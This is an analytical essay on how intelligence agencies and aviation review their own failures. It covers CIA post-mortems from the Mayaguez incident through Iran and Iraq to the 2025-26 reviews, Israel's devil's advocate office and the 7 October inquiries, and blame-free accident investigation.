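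The White House also wanted to know why it had heard so late. The first three urgent messages reached Washington between 5:12 and 5:26 in the morning. Colby heard at 6:30, the president at around 8:00 and Kissinger later still. The duty officers had wanted more information, doubted that the United States could respond immediately with force, and disliked waking their chiefs. Those at the CIA waited until Colby was likely to be up. The year before, the agencies had set up a telephone network for duty officers to confer in a crisis, but nobody used it that morning.

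Within days, Colby's deputy, Samuel Wilson, reported that the system for urgent messages had worked as it should and that its governing directives needed no changes. But the division later did a longer, closer review and found that the procedures were outdated and incomplete and differed from agency to agency.

In CIA's *Rescue of Mayaguez and Its Crew* (1975), a defence intelligence officer noted that a package had gone to the White House on 20 May without the staff's findings on the missed warnings and the delay. The omission may have been innocent, because the package was meant to cover only the instructions that the agencies had issued, and the draft of 21 May discussed both problems.

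Colby put a favourable gloss on the final report, CIA's *Post-Mortem on the Intelligence Community's Performance Before and During the Mayaguez Incident* (1975). He wrote in his covering memo that the agencies had "performed well, displaying both speed and flexibility", before turning to the shortcomings. The memo accompanied the finished report and is dated 12 August, so Colby probably ordered the review before August, the month in which Shryock thought he had ordered it.

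In *Functioning of the Intelligence Community During the Mayaguez Crisis*, Kissinger told Colby that Ford accepted the recommendations on urgent messages but complained about what the CIA had said at the first National Security Council meeting. The CIA had stated as fact that the ship had entered a mainland port or was about to, which was false. Shryock does not mention the error in his account of the post-mortem.

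### What changed afterwards

The clearest result of the 1973 post-mortem was the Alert Memorandum, a short warning that agencies could agree on by secure telephone and deliver in a way that made senior officials almost certain to read it. An officer in one of the line units had the idea, and Colby and his staff introduced the memos in 1974. They addressed Kissinger's complaint that a warning was not a warning unless it reached him. By the summer of 1975 the agencies had issued more than twenty.

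The division surveyed the memos and concluded that the system worked well because top officials were receiving and reading them. But it was checking a reform that its own work had prompted, and whether officials read the warnings does not show whether they were correct. The memos could deliver a warning more reliably, but only after someone had recognised the danger. Nobody issued a memo before the Mayaguez was seized, because the officer who would have started one depended on analysts who had not noticed the pattern.

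Shryock also credits the division with improving contact among the agencies' duty offices and repairing the procedures for urgent messages. He counts telephone conferencing among the improvements in contact, but a conferencing network already existed in May 1975 and the duty officers did not use it. The work on urgent messages came after the Mayaguez incident, and Shryock gives no evidence of how the repaired system performed in a later crisis.

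Another proposal took almost three years to carry out. During a crisis, readers usually received four separate situation reports, each issued several times a day. In 1973 the reviewers suggested replacing them with one. The draft of May 1975 confirms that the project had stalled. It resumed only after an order from the president, and the agencies agreed on a charter in 1976. They issued the first joint report during a crisis about two months later.

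Some of the division's proposals were not adopted. In February 1975 the Intelligence Board changed an estimate at the last minute to say that the Arabs might attack Israel within days, because one member had brought new information to the meeting. A more reassuring paper, approved by all the main agencies, had appeared shortly before. The division's confidential report on this episode recommended that the board send disputed estimates back to the analysts for checking, and that any agency contradicting a joint paper say so openly. Both rules would have constrained senior officials, whereas most of the successful reforms changed how messages travelled.

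The division also tried to review ordinary work, which could have supplied the comparison cases that a study of failures lacks. In a trial in November 1974, its reviewers judged more than half of 99 current intelligence items "marginal" or "filler". From February 1975, the division published such assessments in its journal, the *Review of National Intelligence*. But the reviewers rated the usefulness and quality of reports and did not systematically score forecasts, so readers could not tell from the journal whether the analysts were usually right.

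### Failures that nobody properly reviewed

The agencies' failure over the coup in Portugal did not get a proper review, and Shryock suggests that this was because it had not embarrassed them enough. He thought that the collapse of Cambodia and South Vietnam in 1975 and Cuba's intervention in Angola later that year also deserved a full post-mortem but did not get one.

Colby requested papers on Vietnam and Angola. The division hurriedly wrote the first Vietnam paper and finished it before Saigon fell. A second was produced several months later under a National Intelligence Officer. Its main drafters were examining their own performance. The National Intelligence Officers then reviewed their own work on Angola in a paper that Shryock did not consider objective. The division had been created to replace self-reviews of this kind, but Colby still commissioned them.

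A fourth case arose in 1976, after the programme had ended, when the CIA and the other agencies raised their estimate of Soviet military spending from 6% of national output to between 11% and 13%. Shryock thought this might also have warranted a post-mortem, because it cast doubt on how the CIA estimated costs.

### Why the programme ended

Resentment had been building. At a meeting of the Intelligence Board in February 1975, members questioned the qualifications of the new journal's writers, and one defence intelligence official asked, "Who are all these anonymous people?" The division answered with a survey showing that all but one of its officers had at least eight years of professional intelligence experience. The harshest response to the trial issue had come from Daniel Graham, by then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who objected to its tone and to its reviews of his agency's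 notices. Graham had been in charge of Colby's review staff when the post-mortem programme began.

In 1975, Otis Pike's House committee, which was investigating the intelligence agencies, obtained some of the post-mortems by threatening a subpoena. Shryock thought its staff were more eager to condemn the agencies than to understand why they had failed. The committee wanted to publish classified material from the post-mortem on the 1973 war, but Ford refused. The committee eventually backed down, but intelligence officers had learned from the dispute that outsiders could use a candid internal review against them. Their reviews had no legal protection equivalent to that of some aviation safety reports.

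Shryock had reason to resent the committee, and his account of it is one-sided. The contents page of the Pike Committee report lists chapters on three subjects the division had reviewed (the 1973 war, India and Cyprus), but also one on Portugal, which the agencies had not reviewed.

Shryock gives several other reasons for the end of the programme, including its own shortcomings and the loss of its main sponsors, but doubts that they would have been enough without the committee and the public anger over CIA abuses. The dates partly support him. The programme stopped in autumn 1975, before Colby left office in January 1976 and Wilson in April, so their departures better explain why nobody revived the post-mortems than why the programme stopped. Marchio cites a December 1975 memo that blames the House committee's demands for delays to the journal, but Shryock wrote it, so it is not independent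 confirmation. Marchio also points to opposition from the agencies, and the trouble over the charter began well before the House investigation. The investigation probably ended a programme that already had little support.

By October 1976, staff in the office that replaced the division were wondering whether post-mortems were "a thing of the past". They also asked whether any future ones should examine only how the system had operated and leave out the analysts' judgements, which "always draw heaviest fire". That limit would have excluded the most important finding about the 1973 war. The staff eventually decided to write post-mortems only when required.

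## Did later reviews improve US intelligence analysis?

Two years after the intelligence staff decided to write post-mortems only when required, the CIA failed to foresee the revolution in Iran. The agency has reviewed its analysis several times since, and its analysts probably reason more carefully than they did in the 1970s, but the evidence for this is thin and comes largely from the impressions of people who took part in the reviews. The central mistake in the Iranian case, an untested assumption, recurred in Iraq 24 years later.

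### An outsider studies the failure in Iran

In September 1978 Robert Bowie, the head of the CIA's analytic directorate, told Congress that the unrest in Iran was troubling but seemed to be diminishing. A few weeks later, riots drove the Shah to install a military government. Bowie asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist who was consulting for the CIA, to find out how the directorate had got it so wrong. Jervis later published most of his study in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), along with officials' comments and an account of how he did it.

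Jervis was an outsider, but Bowie set the limits of the study, and Bowie's own testimony was part of the record under review. Jervis could judge what analysts had made of their information, but he was not to look far into US policy or the quality of the information. Bowie did not tell other agencies about the study. He gave Jervis a partner who was about to retire and so had no career to lose, but who turned out to be a close friend of the lead Iran analyst. Jervis worried that readers would think the study too lenient, so he refused to give Bowie progress reports. But he also expected the study to leak, and he cut several pages on US policy because he feared that critics would use them against President Carter.

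The study was 186 pages long, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Jervis read cables from the embassy, the consulates and the CIA station from mid-1977 to early November 1978, compared them with what the directorate had published, and interviewed analysts and managers. The lead analyst, whom the CIA had forced into retirement, spoke freely. Others were guarded, and Jervis eventually realised that his report could further damage their careers. They remembered what they had thought but often not when, even for events only three or four months old.

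Jervis's most important finding concerned a belief that the analysts could not have corrected in time. They assumed that the Shah would crush the protests by force if he were in real danger, so they took his restraint as evidence that he was not. But a ruler who was never going to crack down would have shown the same restraint, and only a very severe crisis could show which explanation was right. The analysts did have a clue in the embassy's cables, which showed American diplomats urging the Shah to keep liberalising. When Jervis asked how this advice fitted with the crackdown they expected, they were startled and said they had not noticed the mismatch. The CIA did not let analysts comment on US policy, and they had come to ignore that policy.

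The analysts also expected the opposition to split, overestimated the Shah's resolve, underestimated religion, and missed that Iranian nationalists had turned against him because they saw him as an American puppet. Only two political analysts and two economic analysts at the CIA covered Iran, and the two pairs rarely talked to each other. The lead analyst had told the CIA's Tehran station where in the bazaar it might find cassettes of Ayatollah Khomeini's speeches, but the analysts received only one.

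The analysts simply knew very little about the opposition. Jervis also showed that almost none of the reports on domestic politics came from SAVAK, the Shah's secret police. This disproved a popular explanation, which Bowie himself believed, that the CIA had relied on SAVAK for news of the opposition.

### What the CIA's officials made of it

Bowie thought the study suffered from hindsight, because much of it treated the revolution as inevitable. Klaus Knorr, a Princeton professor on the CIA's Senior Review Panel, praised the study but found it a little too harsh for a similar reason.

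Bowie also argued that the analysts had good reason to wait for strong evidence, since estimates had "cried wolf" about the Shah for nearly twenty years. Knorr had read the estimates and found that those from the early 1960s described a violent upheaval as almost certain in the long run but not imminent. He doubted that such distant warnings could have made later analysts complacent. Knorr seems to be right, since a long-range forecast is not a false alarm just because the event has not happened yet. From 1966 the estimates described the Shah's position as solid, a change Knorr could not explain.

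David Blee, the senior intelligence officer for the region until July 1978, corrected Jervis's claim that work on a new estimate of Iran began only because the last one was old. Blee said he had asked for the new estimate because he was worried about the Shah's position. He also recalled that the Defense Intelligence Agency's representatives had orders to oppose his title, "Iran: How Reliable an Ally?", because it seemed to cast doubt on US military aid.

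That matters because Jervis had found no clear sign that policy influenced the analysis. His reasoning was good. The State Department's intelligence bureau was closer to the policy than the CIA but more pessimistic about the Shah, and most journalists, who had no stake in his survival, saw the danger no sooner. But a reviewer confined to one directorate could easily miss orders that another agency gave its staff.

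William Leonhart, a former ambassador on the same panel, complained that Jervis kept asking for more thorough analysis without saying what conclusions it would have produced. Jervis later answered that better analysis would have made the CIA less certain but would not have fundamentally changed its conclusion. He also doubted that an earlier warning would have produced an effective policy, because the government was so divided over Iran.

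Jervis heard nothing back from the CIA about his study, not even a thank-you. About six months later, the head of the political analysis office told him that managers would soon invite him to a retreat to discuss what to do, but no invitation came. Bowie's successor circulated the study in December 1979 with a note urging analysts to read it, but according to Jervis it went only to branch chiefs in one office. The CIA later used it in training courses, and some friends told Jervis that it had a noticeable effect there. He still called the CIA's handling of the study a missed opportunity. Nobody had asked him for recommendations, and among the commentators only Knorr raised the question of remedies.

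The gap between political and economic specialists narrowed under President Reagan, when a new director reorganised the analysts by region. Jervis does not claim credit for this change. By 2010 he thought that analysts were better trained and more open to outside views than in 1978. But the only later case he examined was Iraq's weapons, on which the agencies had spent far more effort than on Iran. He acknowledged that a country given the priority Iran once had might still get much the same treatment.

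### Why the Iraq estimate was wrong

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment, which said Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. After the 2003 invasion, it emerged that Iraq had virtually none.

The Director of Central Intelligence hired four retired senior officers, led by the former CIA deputy director Richard Kerr, to help evaluate the agencies' work. Their first two reports were secret. The first recorded the agencies' pre-war judgements without discussing whether they were right, which is a sensible way to limit hindsight bias. In their third report, *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, which was written for the public, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) looked for the deeper causes.

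Reviewers found that analysts had relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and had not questioned established assumptions. Intelligence collectors made this worse by seeking details of programmes they assumed were active, without checking whether they existed. The agencies treated missing information as a gap to fill rather than a reason for doubt. Clandestine reports also described the same source in different ways, so analysts thought more people had confirmed the story than actually had. Three drafters wrote separate sections of the estimate in three weeks to meet a deadline for a debate in Congress.

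Kerr's group also compared the failure on Iraq's weapons with successes, which few post-mortems do. The agencies had largely been right about how the war would go, about Iraq's links to al-Qaeda and about what would follow Saddam Hussein's fall. Their forecasts of post-war Iraq also rested on little hard information, so a lack of evidence cannot fully explain the error on weapons. The group thought expertise made the difference. Regional experts had informed the post-war forecasts, whereas technical specialists had assessed the weapons without review by colleagues with broader knowledge. The comparison covers only a few topics in one country, and the explanation would appeal to retired officers who admired the in-depth research of the Cold War. The comparison is still better evidence than a list of mistakes from the failure alone.

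The CIA's analytic directorate also wrote a series of retrospective papers about its own work. "Misreading Intentions", a January 2006 paper from the series obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), blamed "analyst liabilities", such as the failure to look at events from the standpoint of a paranoid dictatorship. According to a passage quoted by Time, Iraq's leaders seemed to have panicked when international inspections proved more intrusive than expected, and had secretly destroyed much of their undeclared material and the evidence of it. Iraq would then have struggled to prove the weapons were gone, and its evasiveness looked like an attempt to hide them.

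In this paper the directorate was reviewing itself, the arrangement Shryock distrusted most, yet the authors blamed their own colleagues. Secrecy may have made it easier for them to do so. The archive learned of the paper from a footnote in a Senate Intelligence Committee report (2006), which discussed the series in an appendix, and the CIA took almost six years to release the paper.

The outside reviewers disagreed with Kerr's group mainly over how analysts had presented their evidence. In 2004 the Senate committee criticised the CIA for presenting guesswork as fact and relying on a handful of unreliable sources, according to a commentary in OODA Loop (2004). Kerr and colleagues thought that many of the written reports carried suitable caveats, but that nobody reconsidered the assumptions as the caveats accumulated. They also thought that officials who briefed policymakers in person probably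 sounded more certain than the facts allowed. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, known as the WMD Commission, found failings at every stage, starting with the collection of intelligence. It found no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and concluded that they "were simply wrong".

Kerr's group left open whether political pressure had contributed. Policymakers constantly questioned analysts about Iraq and al-Qaeda, but the analysts still insisted that the two had no working relationship. On weapons, analysts and policymakers already agreed, so pressure may have discouraged analysts from reconsidering, though the group doubted that reconsidering would have changed such firmly held views. Jervis rejects pressure as the main explanation. The insiders criticised the reasoning about as strongly as the outsiders did, but were less critical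 of how the agencies had presented it.

### Permanent evaluation after 2004

Kerr's group warned that reorganising the agencies would not improve analysis unless daily work changed as well. In 2004 Congress reorganised them through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which put a Director of National Intelligence over the agencies. But the act also provided a charter for what became the Office of Analytic Integrity and Standards, which evaluates finished reports. The Product Review Division had lacked such a charter.

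The office applies Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and updated in 2015. The directive requires analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations. It also asks analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Evaluators rate how well finished reports meet each standard, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They also survey and interview the officials who read the reports.

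Most of these ratings assess the reasoning in a report, so they cannot replace the kind of forecast scoring used for Canada's analysts. They would have been useful in 2002, when an evaluator could have asked what evidence would show that Iraq had no weapons programmes. But analysts can learn to add what evaluators like to see, such as a paragraph on alternatives, without changing how they think.

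It is hard to establish whether analysis has improved under this system. Marchio, who worked in the office, wrote in 2018 that people inside and outside the agencies were questioning the value of the programme and even of the standards. He gave no ratings from different years, which might have answered their doubts. Old disputes also continued under the charter. Some agencies resisted evaluation and questioned the evaluators' qualifications and methods, and they disagreed over what the office should share with Congress and with other agencies.

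The system has at least lasted much longer than its predecessor. Marchio argues in his book *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (spring 2026) that many reforms of the 2000s had first appeared in the 1970s, then disappeared and had to be rediscovered. He joined the office in August 2006, led a rewrite of the directive in 2014 and was still evaluating analysis when the book came out.

### Reviews ordered by a new director

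Written standards for reasoning let a reviewer fault an assessment without showing that it was wrong. In May 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review of the December 2016 assessment of Russia's interference in that year's presidential election. He was especially interested in the judgement that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. Events had exposed the errors on Iran and Iraq before anyone ordered a review. No comparable event preceded Ratcliffe's review, though the presidency had changed hands.

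The Directorate of Analysis carried out CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), and its head addressed the result to Ratcliffe, according to the review's first page. The reviewers criticised the rushed timetable and the "excessive involvement of agency heads", according to New India Abroad. They also faulted John Brennan, the director in 2016, for demanding that the assessment include the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia. TRT World's *CIA challenges probe into Russia's support for Trump in 2016 election* (2025) reported that the reviewers thought the judgement about Putin's aim deserved only "moderate confidence", the rating the National Security Agency had given it. Yet they found no reason to retract the judgement and called the assessment as a whole defensible, according to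 The Japan Times (2025).

The criticism of procedure seems fair. Kerr's group had objected to the hasty drafting of the Iraq estimate for similar reasons, and analysts find it harder to disagree when an agency head takes part in the drafting. The reviewers also praised much of the earlier work, which they probably would not have done if they were only writing what Ratcliffe wanted to hear.

Critics objected more to what Ratcliffe did with the review. He had challenged the Russia investigation as a congressman, and as Director of National Intelligence he released Russian allegations about Democrats while acknowledging that they might be untrue (Stars and Stripes, 2025). After publishing the review, he wrote that Trump had trusted him to help end the "weaponization" of intelligence (The Washington Times, 2025). DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, accused him of encouraging people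 to rewrite history. Brian Taylor, a political scientist quoted in the Maxwell School's *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report Criticizing Investigation of Russia's Support* (2025), pointed out that the reviewers had not addressed the underlying evidence. The review's findings support only a narrow complaint about procedure and confidence.

In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 CIA assessments from the previous decade. Trump's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out after reading hundreds, and an internal review led by the CIA's deputy director agreed that they fell short of the agency's standards, according to *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas, 2026). The CIA published three of them, which covered gay and transgender activists in the Middle East, women in white extremist movements, and shortages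 of contraceptives during the pandemic.

The withdrawals can also be defended as an overdue correction. The three reports came out under three presidents, including Trump in his first term, so the board was not looking only at his opponents' years in office. PJ Media's *Biased Spies* (2026), a commentary that welcomed the withdrawals, objected that the contraceptives report relied on groups such as Planned Parenthood, which have a stake in the subject. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had been sending such reports back for years because they contained "no intelligence". However, his complaint is about relevance, and a report can waste analysts' time without being politically biased.

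An official told The New York Times that most of the withdrawn reports the CIA did not publish concerned diversity, equity and inclusion, according to News' *CIA retracts or revises 19 intelligence assessments* (2026). That subject was also a political target of the administration whose appointees chose the reports. Former officials disputed that the reports were flawed. To show that it had applied the standards evenly, the board would have to disclose how it chose the hundreds of reports it read and how it rated those whose conclusions the administration liked. It could also have given reviewers copies without dates or the names of the directors in office, although the subjects alone would have revealed much of that information.

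Some CIA staff think pressure from above has already harmed the agency's work, according to Atlantic reporting relayed by Raw Story in *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026). *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and lost security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet. This is hard to test by rating finished reports, because evaluators never see the ones that analysts were afraid to write.

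## What did Israel's intelligence review department change?

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence gave officers in a review department the job of disagreeing with their colleagues. This brought dissenting views to senior leaders. The head of the department says he warned four times in September 2023 that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, might soon start a confrontation. But the army kept its view that Hamas was deterred, and Hamas attacked on 7 October.

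### The reforms after 1973

The Agranat Commission found that the Directorate of Military Intelligence, known as Aman, had held too firmly to a theory called "the conception". Under this theory, Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. Aman had few rivals who might have challenged it.

The commission wanted the prime minister to appoint an adviser to coordinate the intelligence agencies and present their unified opinion. Several attempts soon failed, according to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007). The agencies indicated that they would isolate any such adviser, and prime ministers did not want a go-between. Reforms that added competing opinions lasted longer. The army's regional commands began to write assessments that competed with Aman's, and the foreign ministry, the Mossad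 (the foreign intelligence service) and the Shin Bet (the domestic security service) each acquired its own analysts.

Aman also set up a review department, which Israelis often call the devil's advocate office or Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite seems likely". The department is closer to a red team than to a post-failure review body. American agencies tried to create a devil's advocacy programme after the same war, as Marchio (2023) recounts in *Analytical Tradecraft*.

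The office criticises papers by Aman's analysts and writes opinion papers against them. It also chooses some subjects itself and describes how the situation might suddenly get much worse, even when the defence establishment thinks this unlikely. Its memos go directly to the director of military intelligence and all major decision makers, so the analysts' managers apparently cannot block them. However, the office is part of Aman, and the director who receives its memos is also responsible for the assessments it disputes.

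Kuperwasser wrote that the office's staff were very experienced, that analysts respected them, and that their conclusions received strong consideration. He had run Aman's research division for five years until June 2006, so he was partly judging his own response to criticism.

Any analyst can also write a "different opinion" memo disputing his own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser said that senior officers did not criticise analysts for doing so, but few wrote one. He suggested that the official assessments might already include their opinions. Analysts who feared for their careers, or who thought nobody would listen, would also write few memos.

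### Four warnings in September 2023

The account of the office's warnings comes from its head, whose name the press withheld. He described them in a letter of 3 December 2023 quoted by Channel 12, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He wrote that his notes of 21 and 26 September had gone to all the decision makers in the army and the political leadership. He also made his case in a speech at an annual strategy session on 26 September and at a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day.

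He disputed the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He thought Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and because the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery.

This was a good forecast, but less specific than it seems in hindsight. A "confrontation" could have meant rocket fire. The passages quoted from the letter contain no probability and do not mention a ground invasion, so a commander who believed them might still have prepared for the wrong attack. The officer also wrote the letter after the attack, when he had an incentive to remember his warnings as clear. The September notes would be much better evidence.

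The official findings are consistent with his account but do not confirm it. A panel that later checked the army's investigations found that senior military officials had warned in 2023 that internal processes were weakening Israel's deterrence. It also found that the army had not adjusted its readiness or deployment. The army's statement on the panel's findings, as Israel National News published it, does not mention the office's notes or how anyone responded to them.

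### The army investigates itself

In January 2024, political pressure ended a plan for an outside panel, according to Ynet's *Inside IDF's secret probes of the Oct. 7 massacre and its failures*. In March, Herzi Halevi, who had been chief of staff during the attack, ordered the army to investigate itself. It was to conduct 48 inquiries into individual battles and four into wider subjects: intelligence, decisions on the night before the attack, Southern Command's defence of the area, and past policy towards Gaza. About 400 officers took part.

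The army released its core conclusions in February 2025. It admitted a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas that went back decades, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), but did not publish the full investigation. It circulated a 15-page summary, which it described in a covering message as not entirely official. In *The verdict is clear*, Shoval (2025) thought the investigations resembled a defence statement and complained that the chief of staff was essentially investigating himself. In a poll reported by DW, only 6% of respondents thought the military inquiry was enough.

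Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, had the investigations checked. In March 2025 he appointed a panel of former senior officers under Sami Turgeman, a retired general who had once led Southern Command, according to Fabian, in *New IDF chief appoints external panel to evaluate army's Oct. 7 probes*. The panel interviewed about 80 people and examined 25 investigations, 24 by the General Staff and one into the massacre at the Nova music festival. The Jewish Chronicle reported the grades:

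| Grade | Investigations | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | Professional and comprehensive enough to learn from |
| Orange | 10 | Established the facts but did not identify the failures or the changes needed |
| Red | 5 | Unsatisfactory |

The Nova investigation was among those graded orange. JNS's *IDF chief takes first step toward holding brass accountable for Oct. 7* lists the five rejected investigations as those into the General Staff's conception of Hamas, the night before the attack, the Operations Branch, operational planning and the navy. The one on the night before the attack fell short of the army's standards. Most of the five dealt with beliefs and decisions at the top of the army, where an investigator has to judge people who may decide his next job. Shlomi Binder, who had led the Operations Branch, was by then head of military intelligence.

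Meir Finkel, a member of the panel, described such pressure on investigators under Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff before Halevi. In an army journal article quoted by Israel National News' *'Culture of lies'*, he wrote that the investigators had tried to please Kochavi because they feared that telling the truth would cost them promotion. He also thought the army's portrayal of its 2021 operation in Gaza as a great success had contributed to the misjudgement of Hamas.

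Finkel nevertheless rejected an officer's claim that Halevi had organised a cover-up, and the panel found that all the commanders had tried to investigate truthfully. But it also found that the army had not adequately investigated its handling of "Jericho Wall", Hamas's plan to invade Israel. Sincere officers can still write an inadequate report, particularly if nobody asks them to examine the most important subject. The panel also concluded that army units had high-quality intelligence that could have prompted an alert if analysts had handled it professionally.

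In November 2025 Zamir appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate what the army had done with such reports since 2018. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, military intelligence obtained a detailed version of the plan in May 2022, but most of the senior officers who discussed it thought Hamas was using it to build up its forces and was not about to carry it out. Halevi has said that he learned of the plan only after the attack. Numa was still investigating in July 2026. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* reports that he told an audience that month that some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts.

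### Why the dissent had so little effect

The office may have lacked authority, but that would explain only part of what happened. Kuperwasser describes its right to criticise and circulate memos but mentions no power to demand a reply, order new intelligence collection or raise the alert level. However, the office's head says he put his argument to the director in person and to the other decision makers in writing, and the senior officials who warned about deterrence that year did not get the army to change its readiness either. Letting the office raise the alert level would also be risky, since its job is to argue against the prevailing view even when that view is right.

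Readers may also have learned to give the office's warnings less weight. According to the abstract of a study by Eyal Pascovich, reproduced in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*, a devil's advocate sometimes presents the opposing view artificially. A commander may therefore not know whether whoever wrote a warning believes it.

An office that has to disagree all the time cannot easily signal when it is actually worried. Suppose, hypothetically, that commanders put the chance of an attack next month at 5%. If the office issues a warning before 90% of attacks but also in 80% of quiet months, its warning multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the estimate rises to 5.6%. If it still warns before 90% of attacks but in only 10% of quiet months, a warning multiplies the odds by nine and the estimate rises to 32%.

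That seems a better explanation than a lack of authority, but the evidence for it is indirect. To test it, someone would have to count how often the office had predicted trouble with Hamas in earlier years and how often trouble followed. Readers also had reason to take these warnings seriously, because the office's head repeated his argument four times within a week.

Neither explanation accounts for the other warnings that the army ignored. IDA, a US defence research institute, found that many junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm. Disagreeing was not their job, and the sentries were reporting what they had seen. The rival groups of analysts created after 1973 did not solve the problem either, since such groups add little to each other when they share an assumption. Turgeman's panel found that Southern Command had also failed to give a warning.

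The shared belief that Hamas was deterred was therefore probably a larger obstacle than anything about the office. Stein (2024) traces such beliefs partly to leaders' worldviews and political priorities, which an office inside military intelligence can hardly change. This is not a good reason to abolish the office. Three months after the attack, Michael (2024) still called such work "indispensable" in *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a book about the office. The office might have more effect if it gave its own probability for each warning and the research division had to reply in writing with the evidence that would change its assessment.

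### The dispute over a state commission

The office's head said his notes also went to politicians, but the army's panels could not investigate what politicians did with them. Turgeman's panel did not examine the army's dealings with the government or other security agencies, so it could not test the army's account against the Shin Bet's separate report on its own conduct. Zamir called for a broader investigation when he received the panel's findings.

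A state commission of inquiry, like Agranat's, could examine all of them. It can summon witnesses and make recommendations about individuals. The government decides whether to set one up, but the president of the Supreme Court chooses the members. Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister during the attack, has refused to create one, and his reasons have changed. In January 2024 he said an inquiry in wartime would distract commanders, and by November 2025 he was questioning who would conduct it, according to Wattan News Agency's *بعد 3 سنوات على هجوم 7 أكتوبر.. نتنياهو يماطل في تشكيل لجنة*. He proposed that the coalition and the opposition each choose half the members.

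Udasin reports in *Knesset advances bill to create Oct. 7 inquiry commission* that Netanyahu's allies say Supreme Court rulings hampered soldiers. If so, the court would have a stake in the findings. But Netanyahu's alternative has a worse conflict of interest, because it would let the cabinet set the mandate of an inquiry into the government's own conduct.

In July 2026 a coalition bill for a six-member panel passed its first reading while the opposition boycotted the vote (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). The panel could have operated with as few as three members (The Jerusalem Post, *Gov't to High Court*), so one side's nominees might have been able to proceed alone. Later that month the government told the High Court that it had not had time to pass the law and argued that judges should not rule while the inquiry was a central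 election issue (Bandel, 2026, *Government tells High Court it 'didn't have time' to pass October 7*).

Another outside inquiry, a civilian commission under retired judge Varda Alshech, blamed Netanyahu and the security chiefs in November 2024, but it could not compel officials to testify or hand over secret documents. The state comptroller, who audits the government, had drafted 19 reports on the attack and the war by May 2025, but he said a High Court injunction had delayed the core ones for over a year (State Comptroller of Israel, *State Comptroller and Ombudsman Matanyahu Englman, before the Knesset State Control Committee*, 2025).

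Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority in the election of 27 October 2026, but he stayed on as caretaker prime minister while his rival Gadi Eisenkot tried to form a government. Since the caretaker government would not appoint a commission, the new parliament began to create one by law. Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* reports that parliament voted 65 to 50 on 25 November for a bill to create a five-member commission, which would cover events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026 and publish an interim report within a year. The bill still had to pass three more votes, and Eisenkot had until 6 December to form a government, or two weeks longer with an extension.

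After Turgeman's panel reported, the army released the former heads of intelligence, operations and Southern Command from reserve duty, according to DW. Ganot (2026) reports in *'Targeted killing'* that the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Aryeh Amidror, argues in court files that the army is punishing him for wider failures, while the army cites serious errors before and during the attack. Officers who follow his case may be less candid with the next investigator.

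## Why does aviation separate learning from blame?

Pilots and air traffic controllers have much the same reason to keep quiet as those Israeli officers, since an honest account of a mistake can end a career. Civil aviation tries to solve this by separating accident investigations from proceedings that punish people or award damages. This encourages people to report dangers they might otherwise hide, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on the reports. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls over Washington for years before an airliner and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025.

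### The rule and the independent board

The rule comes from Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation. As quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), the annex makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and says that its purpose is not to apportion blame or liability. Countries can still prosecute people or hear lawsuits after a crash, but the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, says those proceedings must be separate from the investigation. The annex also allows the investigating country to release protected records, such as witness statements, for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations.

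Even an investigator who is not looking for someone to blame needs independence, because the government's own decisions may have helped cause the accident. In 1966 the US Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inside the Department of Transportation. The department also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. Congress removed the Board from the department in 1974, reasoning that it had to keep appraising other agencies' rules and practices and might criticise those agencies or their officials. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's declaration that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent".

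The Board still depends on the organisations it investigates for some of its expertise, and it invites companies, agencies and unions to take part in investigations as parties. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* lists the FAA, the Army, the airline and the helicopter's manufacturer among the parties for the Washington collision. Critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* fear that such experts could bias the findings, and would rather the Board drew on government laboratories and universities. The worry is reasonable, but in this case the Board still put the FAA's decisions first in its statement of the probable cause.

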